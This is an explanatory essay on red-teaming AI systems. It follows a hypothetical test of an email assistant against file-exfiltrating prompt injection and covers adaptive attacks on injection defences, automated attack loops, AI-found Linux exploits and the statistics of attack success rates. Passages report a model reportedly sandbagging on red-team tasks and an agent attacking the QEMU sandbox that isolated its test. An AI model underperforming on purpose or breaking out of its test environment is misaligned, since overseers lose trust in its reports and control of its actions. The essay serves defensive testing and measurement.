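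| Makes a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, above 80%; MELON, 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can misdirect AI agents. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for the fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, compared with over 95% for their adaptive attack. The defences were the same in both tests, so the fixed attacks' low success rates were a very poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

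The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks differ and the table can't be used to rank the defences. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. MELON's two figures suggest that keeping its design secret gave only modest protection.

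The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON and 123 against the filters in their strictest setting. Without the number of attempts against each defence, these counts can't show which was hardest to beat.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants had limited information about the system and limited feedback from it. The comparison favours people a little, because a defence counted as broken in a scenario if any one of hundreds of participants could break it, and a single tester would surely have done worse. But a chatbot that anyone can use may be attacked by many people, so testing it with a crowd is realistic.

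The automated results need caution mainly because the attackers had so many advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their search against the filters also received each filter's verdict and confidence score. A real attacker who emails a company's assistant usually gets no reply, so a 90% success rate in these experiments doesn't mean that nine in ten real attacks would work. The researchers accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

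They reply that a defence isn't secure if breaking it takes only a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware. In any case, the human participants had few of these advantages and still succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The models in their experiments, including Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer models and defences may well hold up better. Developers should let somebody attack their system adaptively before claiming that it does. The researchers recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, and suggest that people who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it themselves.

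### Four weeks with the email assistant

The architects' two testers first record the assistant's version, standing instructions and settings, including the rule that lets it send files to anyone in the address book without approval. They agree with the partners to stop and call if a real client's file leaves the firm, a message reaches a real outsider, the assistant becomes too slow for the staff to use, or they find signs of another intruder.

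On the first day, the red team sends the test mailboxes 200 known attacks from a published list, all in English and each only once. No marked file leaves the firm. If the partners had bought only this test, the result would have shown no weaknesses.

The testers then run 60 campaigns over the rest of the four weeks.

| Attacker | Campaigns | Successful campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 30 | 0 |
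| Criminal in control of a supplier's mailbox | 20 | 3 |
| Employee about to join a competitor | 10 | 4 |

In four of the stranger's campaigns, the assistant selects a marked file and prepares to send it, then asks the employee for approval. The colleague playing the employee refuses each time. These campaigns count as failed attacks because the firm defined success as a file arriving outside the firm. The testers still describe them in the report because a busy architect might have clicked "approve".

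The attack using the supplier's mailbox first succeeds on the sixth day. The assistant recognizes the address, so it sends the file without asking anyone. Two of the three successful campaigns are in Portuguese. In one of them, the message that succeeds has already failed eleven times with identical wording.

On the ninth day the assistant attaches a real client's drawing to a message for the test supplier account. The mailbox belongs to the firm, so no outsider receives the drawing, but the testers have agreed not to touch real files. They stop the test, call the partner and delete their copy. The IT staff offer to restrict the test mailboxes to the folder of fake files. That would be safer, but the assistant would no longer have to choose from thousands of real documents, as it does for other users. The partners decide to block only the three most confidential projects, and the test resumes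 the next morning.

Three days later the company that provides the assistant updates its model. The testers notice because they check the version every morning. They repeat the attacks that have worked so far, and one no longer works. The report gives the version and date for each result, so the partners won't mistake the effect of the update for a repair of their own.

At the end, the testers and the IT staff spend a day comparing the testers' log with the assistant's. As the firm had feared, the assistant's log lists every stolen file as an ordinary sent file. It also doesn't record which incoming email led the assistant to send a file, so the staff could not have traced the attack even if a client had complained.

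### Faults that spoil a test

Warning the defenders is an easy mistake to make, sometimes for good reasons. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another exercise, in which the organisation detected much of the red team's activity on its Linux machines after CISA had alerted it through other channels to the weakness that the team had used to get in. The warning may have been the responsible choice, but the later detections show what the defenders can do once they are told where to look. They are much weaker evidence of whether the defenders would have noticed the attack by themselves.

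This fault usually shows in the timing. If the first alarm comes soon after a warning, and most of the alarms are in the part of the network the warning was about, the defenders probably had help. At the architects' firm, the IT staff knew about the test because they set up the test mailboxes. If the IT staff open the assistant's log on the first morning, after a year in which nobody read it, the partners should not conclude that the firm monitors its assistant.

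Testing a copy that differs from the live system can make the system look stronger or weaker than it is. Some of the weapons testers had to work in a laboratory with simulated communications. The architects' IT staff originally proposed testing a copy of the assistant with an empty address book. That copy would have asked for approval before sending any file, so all three successful attacks from the supplier's mailbox would have failed. A copy without the live system's filters could instead make the system look weaker. Owners can check for such differences by comparing the settings line by line and running a few harmless attacks on both systems to see whether the results match.

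If testers stop at their first success, their report describes one dramatic route, found in the first few days, and has no results for the other objectives. If CISA's team had stopped at the federal organisation's web server, it would have reported only a missing update. The organisation could have installed the update and felt safe while the file of administrator passwords was still on the shared drive. The architects' testers would have stopped on the sixth day, before discovering that the assistant gives employees files from projects they aren't allowed to see.

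## Using AI systems as the attackers

The architects' two testers ran 60 campaigns in four weeks, and one of their successful messages failed eleven times before it worked. Software can make thousands of attempts in a night, with a language model writing each one.

In automated red teaming, an attacking model proposes an attack, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to write its next attempt. The loop ends when an attack works or the budget runs out.

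### How the loop works, and how it fails

The architects could have a model play the criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox. The testers tell the model what such a criminal would be able to do and that its goal is to make the email assistant send out a marked file. The model writes an email, and the assistant reads it and acts. The judge scores each attempt on a scale, because a thousand reports of plain failure would give the attacker very little information: 0 if the assistant ignores the request, 1 if it searches the client folders, 2 if it selects a marked file and 3 if the file leaves the firm. It is worth rewording an email that scores 2, but probably not one that scores 0.

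The attacking model can keep writing variations of one attack. It might write 400 versions of a polite request that scores 1, when a blunt one in Portuguese would have scored 3. It may also refuse to write some attacks, because developers train models not to help with hacking. If its instructions leave out a kind of harm, no step in the loop detects the omission. This is the threat-model coverage gap that Gaikwad describes.

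The target can give misleading results too. A thousand emails in one night may set off a spam filter that a criminal sending three would never trigger, and later attacks then fail because of the filter, not the assistant. If the assistant remembers earlier messages, each attempt also changes the system that the next one attacks. Testers should reset the target between attempts unless they are testing a long conversation.

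Judging whether an attack worked is easy in this example, because the file either arrives or doesn't. But when a chatbot's reply might be dangerous, the judge is usually another language model, which can flag a harmless reply or miss a harmful one. Srivastava and colleagues recommend measuring both errors. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 100 of them work. A judge that recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures will report 288 successes, 198 of them false, so the attack success rate will appear to be 2.9% instead of 1%.

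A person can read the 288 flagged replies and throw out the false ones. The ten successes that the judge missed are much harder to find because they are scattered among the 9,712 replies it did not flag. A random sample of 200 of those replies would have only about a one in five chance of including at least one missed success.

The judge's errors can become more common as the attacker revises its messages to get higher scores, because a reply that only looks dangerous earns the same score as one that is. After enough rounds, the attacker may have become good at fooling the judge without getting any better at attacking the target.

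Srivastava and colleagues add that an attack success rate measured in one session may differ in another, so testers should repeat the whole run several times.

### People with scripts against people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) compared automated and manual attacks on the same tasks. The data are 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025 by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website where people try to break protected language models. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from their own programs. In a typical challenge, the model holds a secret string, and the user wins by extracting it. The site can confirm a win mechanically, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

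Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Of the 347 cases that used automation, the 160 that were purely automated succeeded 76.9% of the time, while the 187 that mixed scripts with manual typing succeeded 63.1% of the time.

"Automated" here means that a person wrote a script. The person usually supplied the idea, and the program tried variations of it. The study therefore compares people who used programs with people who didn't, and can't show how an AI attacker working alone would compare with either.

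The users also chose their own methods. Those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled than the average visitor, and they were far more persistent, averaging 472.5 attempts per automated session compared with 8 per manual session. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the sessions. They labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who typed three messages and closed the page counts as a manual failure. They labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. For less obvious cases, they used a statistical classifier and two language models, which often disagreed. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions, and GPT-4o identified 881.

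Mulla and colleagues point out another bias, but it explains little of the gap. Few people bother to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so scripts are more common on hard challenges. Judging by their success rates on each challenge, the manual users would have solved about 48% if they had attempted the same mix of challenges as the automated users, which is almost exactly what they did solve. Skill and persistence remain likely explanations. Persistence is arguably part of what a script provides, but a more skilled user would have done better with or without one.

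Among successful attacks, manual ones were faster than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. The paper describes them as 5.2 times faster, but its medians give a ratio of nearly eight. The comparison isn't very informative, because easy challenges are quick to solve and people rarely write scripts for them. The times are also measured from the user's first message, so they exclude any time spent writing a script beforehand.

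Two of the successful attacks illustrate the difference. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a film database with a hidden table. A script sent 613 messages that failed. The 614th slightly misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot refused the request but printed the table's contents anyway. Few people would have sent that many messages by hand. In another challenge, a person succeeded in only twelve messages by asking the model to write the answer to a riddle so that they could guess the question.

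Gaikwad lists other comparisons in which automation won on the benchmarks AIRTBench and HarmBench. Several of the AIRTBench researchers also worked on the Crucible study, so the results are not fully independent. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, people did better than the automated search, though hundreds of people took part. Such results are hard to combine, partly because red teaming has no standard definition of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes. The paper argues that automation should complement human judgement instead of replacing it. The Crucible results are compatible with that view, since a person was behind every script.

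### Software flaws without an incident

Automated testers have had their clearest successes in ordinary software, where a computer can check whether an attack crashed the program or took control of it.

In 2025 the researcher Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He says in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he used nothing more complicated than the model's ordinary programming interface. Later models found more flaws. According to an InfoQ report on daily.dev, Anthropic's Claude Code was used to find a remotely exploitable Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. Maintainers confirmed and fixed five flaws from that work.

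A record of past attacks could not have pointed to this flaw because nobody had reported it during those 23 years, though somebody may have used it.

OpenAI did the same kind of work on a much larger scale in mid-October 2026. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a single automated run against Linux that confirmed 948 flaws and produced a patch for each. Each flaw let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, known as "root" access. An attacker would first need to get into the machine, for example with an employee's stolen password.

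The run used the latest version of the Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code. Markovic (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that groups of AI agents did the work in stages.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Search that code for flaws (12 hours) | 2,308 possible flaws |
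| Try to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine (30 hours) | 1,724 reproduced |
| Build working attacks on machines with standard protections | 1,169 that gave full control, and 291 that leaked information |
| Group the full-control attacks by underlying flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The evidence for these flaws is much stronger than a language model's opinion that some code looks dangerous, because the agents had to take over a real system. Human researchers also review each attack, patch and severity rating. In a sample of 166 attacks, OpenAI found ten techniques that its staff had not seen before, and outside specialists in attacking the kernel told the company they had not seen them either.

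Using the model cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian report, compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one attack of this kind. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a contest prize has to cover a person's wages and the risk of finding nothing, while OpenAI's figure leaves out the staff who built the system and checked its work. But the difference is so large that the model would still be cheaper after a substantial correction.

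OpenNET also provides the closest thing to a 2026 contest between people and machines. In Google's kernelCTF competition, entrants attack a specially hardened version of Linux. Of OpenAI's attacks, 21 gained full control in that environment, while all the competition's entrants together had demonstrated 26 such attacks during 2026. One automated run therefore came close to the year's output of some of the world's best specialists, though some of them have probably used AI as well. The result is also a reason for caution about the total of 948 flaws, since most would be much less useful against a carefully restricted machine than against an ordinary desktop.

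Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind its Project Glasswing, on a narrower skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working attacks just twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

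In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of this leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. The Firefox experiment measures how well a model exploits flaws it already knows about, not how well it finds them. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

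Most of this is not red teaming in the strict sense. OpenAI's agents were not imitating a particular attacker, and there were no defenders who might have noticed them. They did one part of a red team's job, finding a way in, and could do that part for a red team.

### Duplicates, mistakes and tired maintainers

Only about three quarters of the possible flaws in OpenAI's run could be reproduced. Of the 1,169 attacks that gave full control, 221 were additional ways to exploit flaws already on the list, so counting attacks instead of flaws would have overstated the number of flaws by almost a quarter.

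In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained control through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to be testing. A judge that checked only for full control would have passed all 200, because the attacks worked. But fixing the flaw named in one of those 20 reports would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each attack uses the right flaw.

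Another agent found a flaw outside Linux. When its attack kept crashing, it traced the cause to a flaw in QEMU, the software that isolated the test machine from the rest of the system. According to OpenNET, the agent included this flaw in its report, and another agent then built an attack on QEMU. The discovery is useful, but a human red team that attacked the software isolating its own test would have had to justify doing so to the client. Anyone who automates an attack needs limits that the software cannot cross, because a written scope may not be enough.

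Other people may already know about a flaw that an AI system finds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's model found were already under public discussion, which leaves roughly 630 that may have been new. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a critical flaw in the web programming language PHP that the company Calif found with an OpenAI model and that the security firm Wiz independently found and reported. Such duplicates waste a maintainer's time. They are also a reason to hurry, because if two friendly teams find a flaw at about the same time, criminals can probably find it too.

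Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to read these reports. The Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three a week, but after AI tools improved it received five to ten a day, according to daily.dev's report. At that rate, 948 reports would amount to three to six months of mail. Most of the earlier AI-generated reports were noise, but many of the new ones are correct, so maintainers can no longer save time by ignoring them. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, that shows a steep rise in recorded flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who are "completely overwhelmed".

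OpenAI itself says that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them, so it plans to do more of the work before a report goes out. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in June to help maintainers, and promised that security engineers would review findings and help with the fixes. The security firm Trail of Bits runs the programme with OpenAI. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the firm privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a library for building web services, and the maintainers fixed them almost immediately.

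A proposed patch saves the maintainers from writing one, but they still have to check that it closes the flaw without breaking anything else. OpenAI says the Linux maintainers are moving quickly. Users also have to install the fixes before their risk can fall.

### The same tools in an attacker's hands

A criminal who runs the same kind of search has an easier job than OpenAI did. They need only one attack that works, lose little if half the results are duplicates, and don't have to write patches or wait for a maintainer to answer.

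Defenders' main advantage is earlier access to the best models. OpenAI used a model it had not yet released, and left the technical details of the attacks out of its post. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, but two months later it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Early access helps only if defenders fix the weaknesses they find before attackers get similar models.

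Fixing a flaw can help attackers for a while. A published patch shows which part of a program was wrong, and a capable model may be able to use it to work out an attack on anyone who has not updated. The Firefox experiment comes close to measuring this danger, because Mozilla had already repaired every flaw involved and the 181 attacks would have worked only against people still using the old version. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners, including the internet company Cloudflare, prepared protections before making the flaws public. An organisation that takes three months to install updates, like the federal one that CISA tested, should probably assume that attackers can use each new patch to find a flaw it has not yet fixed.

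### When an AI tester finds nothing

A model may underperform as a tester without its owners noticing. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra did this. Successful attacks are still equally good evidence, because anyone can run them again and see whether they work, but a test that finds no weaknesses becomes less convincing. If the architects' attacking model sends 5,000 emails over a weekend and no marked file leaves the firm, the assistant may have resisted good attacks, or the attacking model may have written weak ones.

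The easiest precaution is to read some of the emails. An experienced tester can usually tell a serious attempt from a half-hearted one, although a model that holds back only slightly would be hard to catch this way. The firm could also point the attacker at a copy of the assistant with a weakness that the human testers have already exploited, such as the supplier's address that needs no approval. If the model can't get a file out of that copy, its failure against the real assistant means very little. Success against the copy would make that failure stronger evidence that the assistant is secure, provided that the model had no way to tell which copy was the check.

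## Measuring the results, including a test that finds nothing

The architects' testers succeeded in 7 of their 60 campaigns, an attack success rate of 12%. That figure depends partly on how they divided the campaigns among the attackers. They ran 30 campaigns as the stranger, who never succeeded, and 10 as the departing employee, who succeeded four times. If they had run 10 as the stranger and 30 as the departing employee, and each attacker had succeeded at the same rate as before, the overall rate would have been 25% for the same assistant.

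The success rate also depends on what the partners count as an attempt. In one of the Portuguese campaigns, the twelfth message worked. The rate for that campaign is 100% if the whole campaign counts as one attempt, but one in twelve if each message does. The partners therefore need to define an attempt and calculate a separate rate for each attacker.

Even the separate rates are rough. The criminal with the supplier's mailbox succeeded in 15% of campaigns and the employee in 40%. This is weak evidence that the employee is the greater danger, because if both were equally likely to succeed, chance alone would put the employee at least this far ahead about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the employee's success rate, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 12% to 74%.

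### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. The paper's analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. A larger trial would not help, because the two figures would still measure survival over different periods.

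Researchers make this mistake with AI models. One study reported that generation exploitation, which varies how randomly a model chooses its words, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. An older method, GCG, which adds a string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But the researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the new method and kept the most promising one, while they generated only one reply with GCG. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

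The paper's own experiments on two Llama 2 models suggest that the extra tries explain much of the difference. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. In another experiment, the researchers sent one of the models 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although the two studies used different judges. Before crediting an attack's design for its success, testers should check that it works better than sending the plain request the same number of times.

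The requests can also be a poor measure of harm. Some of those 160 asked for help that the AI companies' policies can't reasonably be read to forbid, such as tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model could get a high attack success rate on such a list by helping with requests that are allowed.

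### When the judge is wrong

Two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores because the judge makes different mistakes on each. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attacks succeed half the time against both systems. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both systems, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

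*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges can do very badly on replies to attacks. The researchers attacked four models in five ways and had people label 6,642 of the replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%). The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the replies, and these did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

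These were unusually hard cases, because one judge had already wrongly marked every harmless reply in the collection as harmful. Judges would probably do better on ordinary replies, most of which are plain refusals. The study also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the replies it marked as harmless. But it does show how a search can favor attacks that exploit a judge's mistakes. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Each variation gave the attack another chance to produce a harmless reply that the judge would mark as harmful.

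To correct the reported rate, Schwinn and colleagues multiply it by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In the earlier example of an automated attacker making 10,000 attempts, the judge reported 288 successes, of which 90 were real. Multiplying 2.88% by 90/288 gives 0.9%, which is below the true rate of 1% because the judge missed ten successes. Dividing by the share of real successes that the judge catches, 90%, corrects for those too. Both shares have to come from replies that people have labelled, including some that the judge did not flag.

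When a test finds nothing, the judging errors that matter most are harmful replies that the judge missed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job missed under 3% of the harmful replies. Three small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to grade the replies missed 35%, 83% and 94%. Better instructions or larger models might have done better. If a chatbot gives ten harmful replies during a test, and the worst of these judges makes its mistakes independently, there is a 54% chance that it will miss all ten and the developer will report that the test found nothing.

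### How much a harmful reply would help

Even when a judge correctly finds that a model explained how to do something dangerous, the explanation may not have made anyone more dangerous. The user might have found the same information with a search engine, or might be unable to follow the explanation.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should measure this difference, which they call harmful capability uplift. They object that red team exercises usually end when the model produces harmful text, and that the reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done without the model. They propose an experiment with three arms: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people with both. Uplift is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If 30% of people complete a task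 with the model and 10% complete it without, the uplift is 3.

The experiment needs a group working without the model, because a 30% success rate among people with the model could mean a large uplift or none. These experiments are expensive, and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills. It is uncertain how well success at that task predicts success at building a weapon. Reporting uplift as a ratio can also mislead. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% and one from 10% to 50% both give an uplift of 5, but the second adds a hundred times as many capable people.

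A cheaper approach is to have experts grade how much of the work a reply leaves for the user. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI does this. Graders first score the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. Then they score the reply. A user who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to point it at a target. The same working scanner is rated a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if they named a victim.

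Oathout and colleagues also report success rates for six models on the same 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The worst, a model with downloadable weights, gave an offensive and usable answer to 44% of them. The two best did so on less than 1%. An AI judge marked the answers, but its errors probably can't explain a gap this wide. If one model refuses to help, an attacker can download another, so a realistic experiment on uplift should perhaps give the unaided group the downloadable model as well as a search engine.

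### No success in 300 tries

The stranger failed in all 30 campaigns against the architects' assistant. The partners pay for one more day of testing to get a more reliable estimate. A program randomly picks 300 emails from a large pool of attacks a stranger could send, and sends each to a freshly reset test mailbox. No marked file leaves the firm in any of the 300 tests.

The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The partners can ask how large p could be before a clean result became very surprising, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

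p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. With no successes in n independent tries, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 tries, that is 1%. For the 30 campaigns, it is 10%.

"With 95% confidence" means that if the assistant's rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would find nothing at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the partners had reason to believe beforehand.

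The rule of three is useful whenever a count is zero. In an uplift experiment, for example, nobody in an unaided group of 20 people might complete the task. Dividing the aided group's success rate by zero makes the uplift infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But zero successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, so the model may only have made a fairly hard task easier.

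A rate below 1% may not be low enough for the architects. If one stranger's email in a thousand would work, a test of 300 emails would still have a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of recording no successes. A criminal who sent a thousand such emails would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of obtaining at least one building plan.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the system fails at a risky rate or at an acceptable one. In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is half the risky one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the risky system divided by the chance of one from the acceptable system:

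((1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ.

The new odds that the system is risky are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence.

The architects' 300 clean tries are good evidence about fairly common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.22, and partners who began by thinking the two equally likely would lower the probability that the assistant is at the risky rate from 50% to 18%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86, and the probability would fall only to 46%.

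Kaur calculates how many clean tries a tester would need for several standards of evidence.

| What the clean result should achieve | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Be less than 5% likely if the system is risky | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
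| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts out thinking a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, should require the evidence in the last row of the table.

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to meet every standard for a failure rate of 1%, but only the weakest standard for a rate of 0.1%. Kaur uses this to answer critics who say that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A clean result on a few hundred prompts can be strong evidence about a common failure. For a catastrophic failure that happens once in 100,000 tries, even a benchmark of 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds, and developers should look for other evidence.

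Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much information. The comparison is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure is also evidence that the failure rate is acceptable. A risky system would fail about five times in 520 tries, and an acceptable one two or three times. But one reproducible failure still proves that the weakness exists, and no number of clean tries can disprove that.

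The numbers in the table depend on which failure rate counts as acceptable. A 0.1% rate is hard to tell from a 0.05% one, so it takes 4,602 tries without a failure to cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were. If the alternative is a system that practically never fails, about 2,300 are enough. The assistant's true rate could also be some other value, such as 0.3%, and someone who considers the whole range will reach a less definite conclusion. Kaur acknowledges that published failure rates for advanced models are sparse, and treats the contrast between 1% and 0.01% as more reliable than any single percentage.

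### Tries that are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's table assume independent tries. The architects' 300 emails might come from 30 basic attacks, each in ten wordings. If the assistant resists one wording, it will probably resist the other nine, so the firm would learn less from these 300 emails than from 300 unrelated attacks.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research. The tester divides the number of tries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar tries in each group and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree. With ten wordings per group and a low ρ of 0.1, the 300 emails count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all ten wordings always gave the same result, the emails would count as only 30 independent tries, and the limit would be 10%. The correction is approximate, and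 a careful analyst would model the groups directly.

Test results can confuse readers when they count prompts rather than responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts and reported that it gave a harmful response in four cases. Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the four cases were prompts, not responses. For one of those prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. About 1.2% of prompts therefore led to a harmful response, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out the percentage of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to a user who sees one response.

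Campaigns by a skilled tester are an extreme case, because each attempt builds on the one before. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, and requires the next trial to have a different tester, or at least to carry nothing over from the first. If the stranger's 30 campaigns contained 3,000 emails, the upper limit on the success rate would still be 3 divided by 30, or 10%. Dividing by the number of emails would give 0.1%, which is a hundred times too low.

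A campaign can still provide far more evidence than a single prompt. Suppose a team would break a risky system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the system is risky fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much if a risky system failed on 0.1% of prompts.

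However, if the team would break the acceptable system 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than that single failed campaign. This could happen if the team's judge flagged nearly everything. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to a test's quality. A good test often succeeds against risky systems but rarely against acceptable ones. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

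### Checking that the test can find the weakness

A positive control is a copy of the system with a known weakness, like the one the architects could use to check their AI attacker. Testing against it shows how often an attack works when the weakness is there. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build models that would serve as controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

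The architects already have something close to a positive control. In four of the stranger's 30 campaigns, the assistant selected a marked file and prepared to send it, and only the colleague's refusal stopped it. Those four campaigns would have succeeded against a copy of the assistant that never asks for approval, so the testers can exploit a missing approval step in about 13% of campaigns. If the real assistant lacked the step, there would be only a 1.4% chance of all 30 campaigns failing.

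That is good evidence that the approval step works against strangers, but the 13% comes from only four successes. The true figure could be as low as 4%, and then there would be nearly a one-in-three chance that 30 campaigns would all fail. A better control would use new campaigns, run by testers who don't know which copy they are attacking, because they may try harder if they know that success is possible. It would also make the comparison unreliable if the target model recognised only one of the two as a test.

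A tester who finds one kind of weakness may miss another. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared the flaws that AI models found in computer code with those listed by the security company Snyk's own scanner. Claude Opus 4.6, at a medium setting, found all the listed flaws of some kinds, including those that let an attacker send commands to a database, but none of several other kinds, including insecure connections. A control that used only a database flaw would not have shown that the model missed these other kinds.

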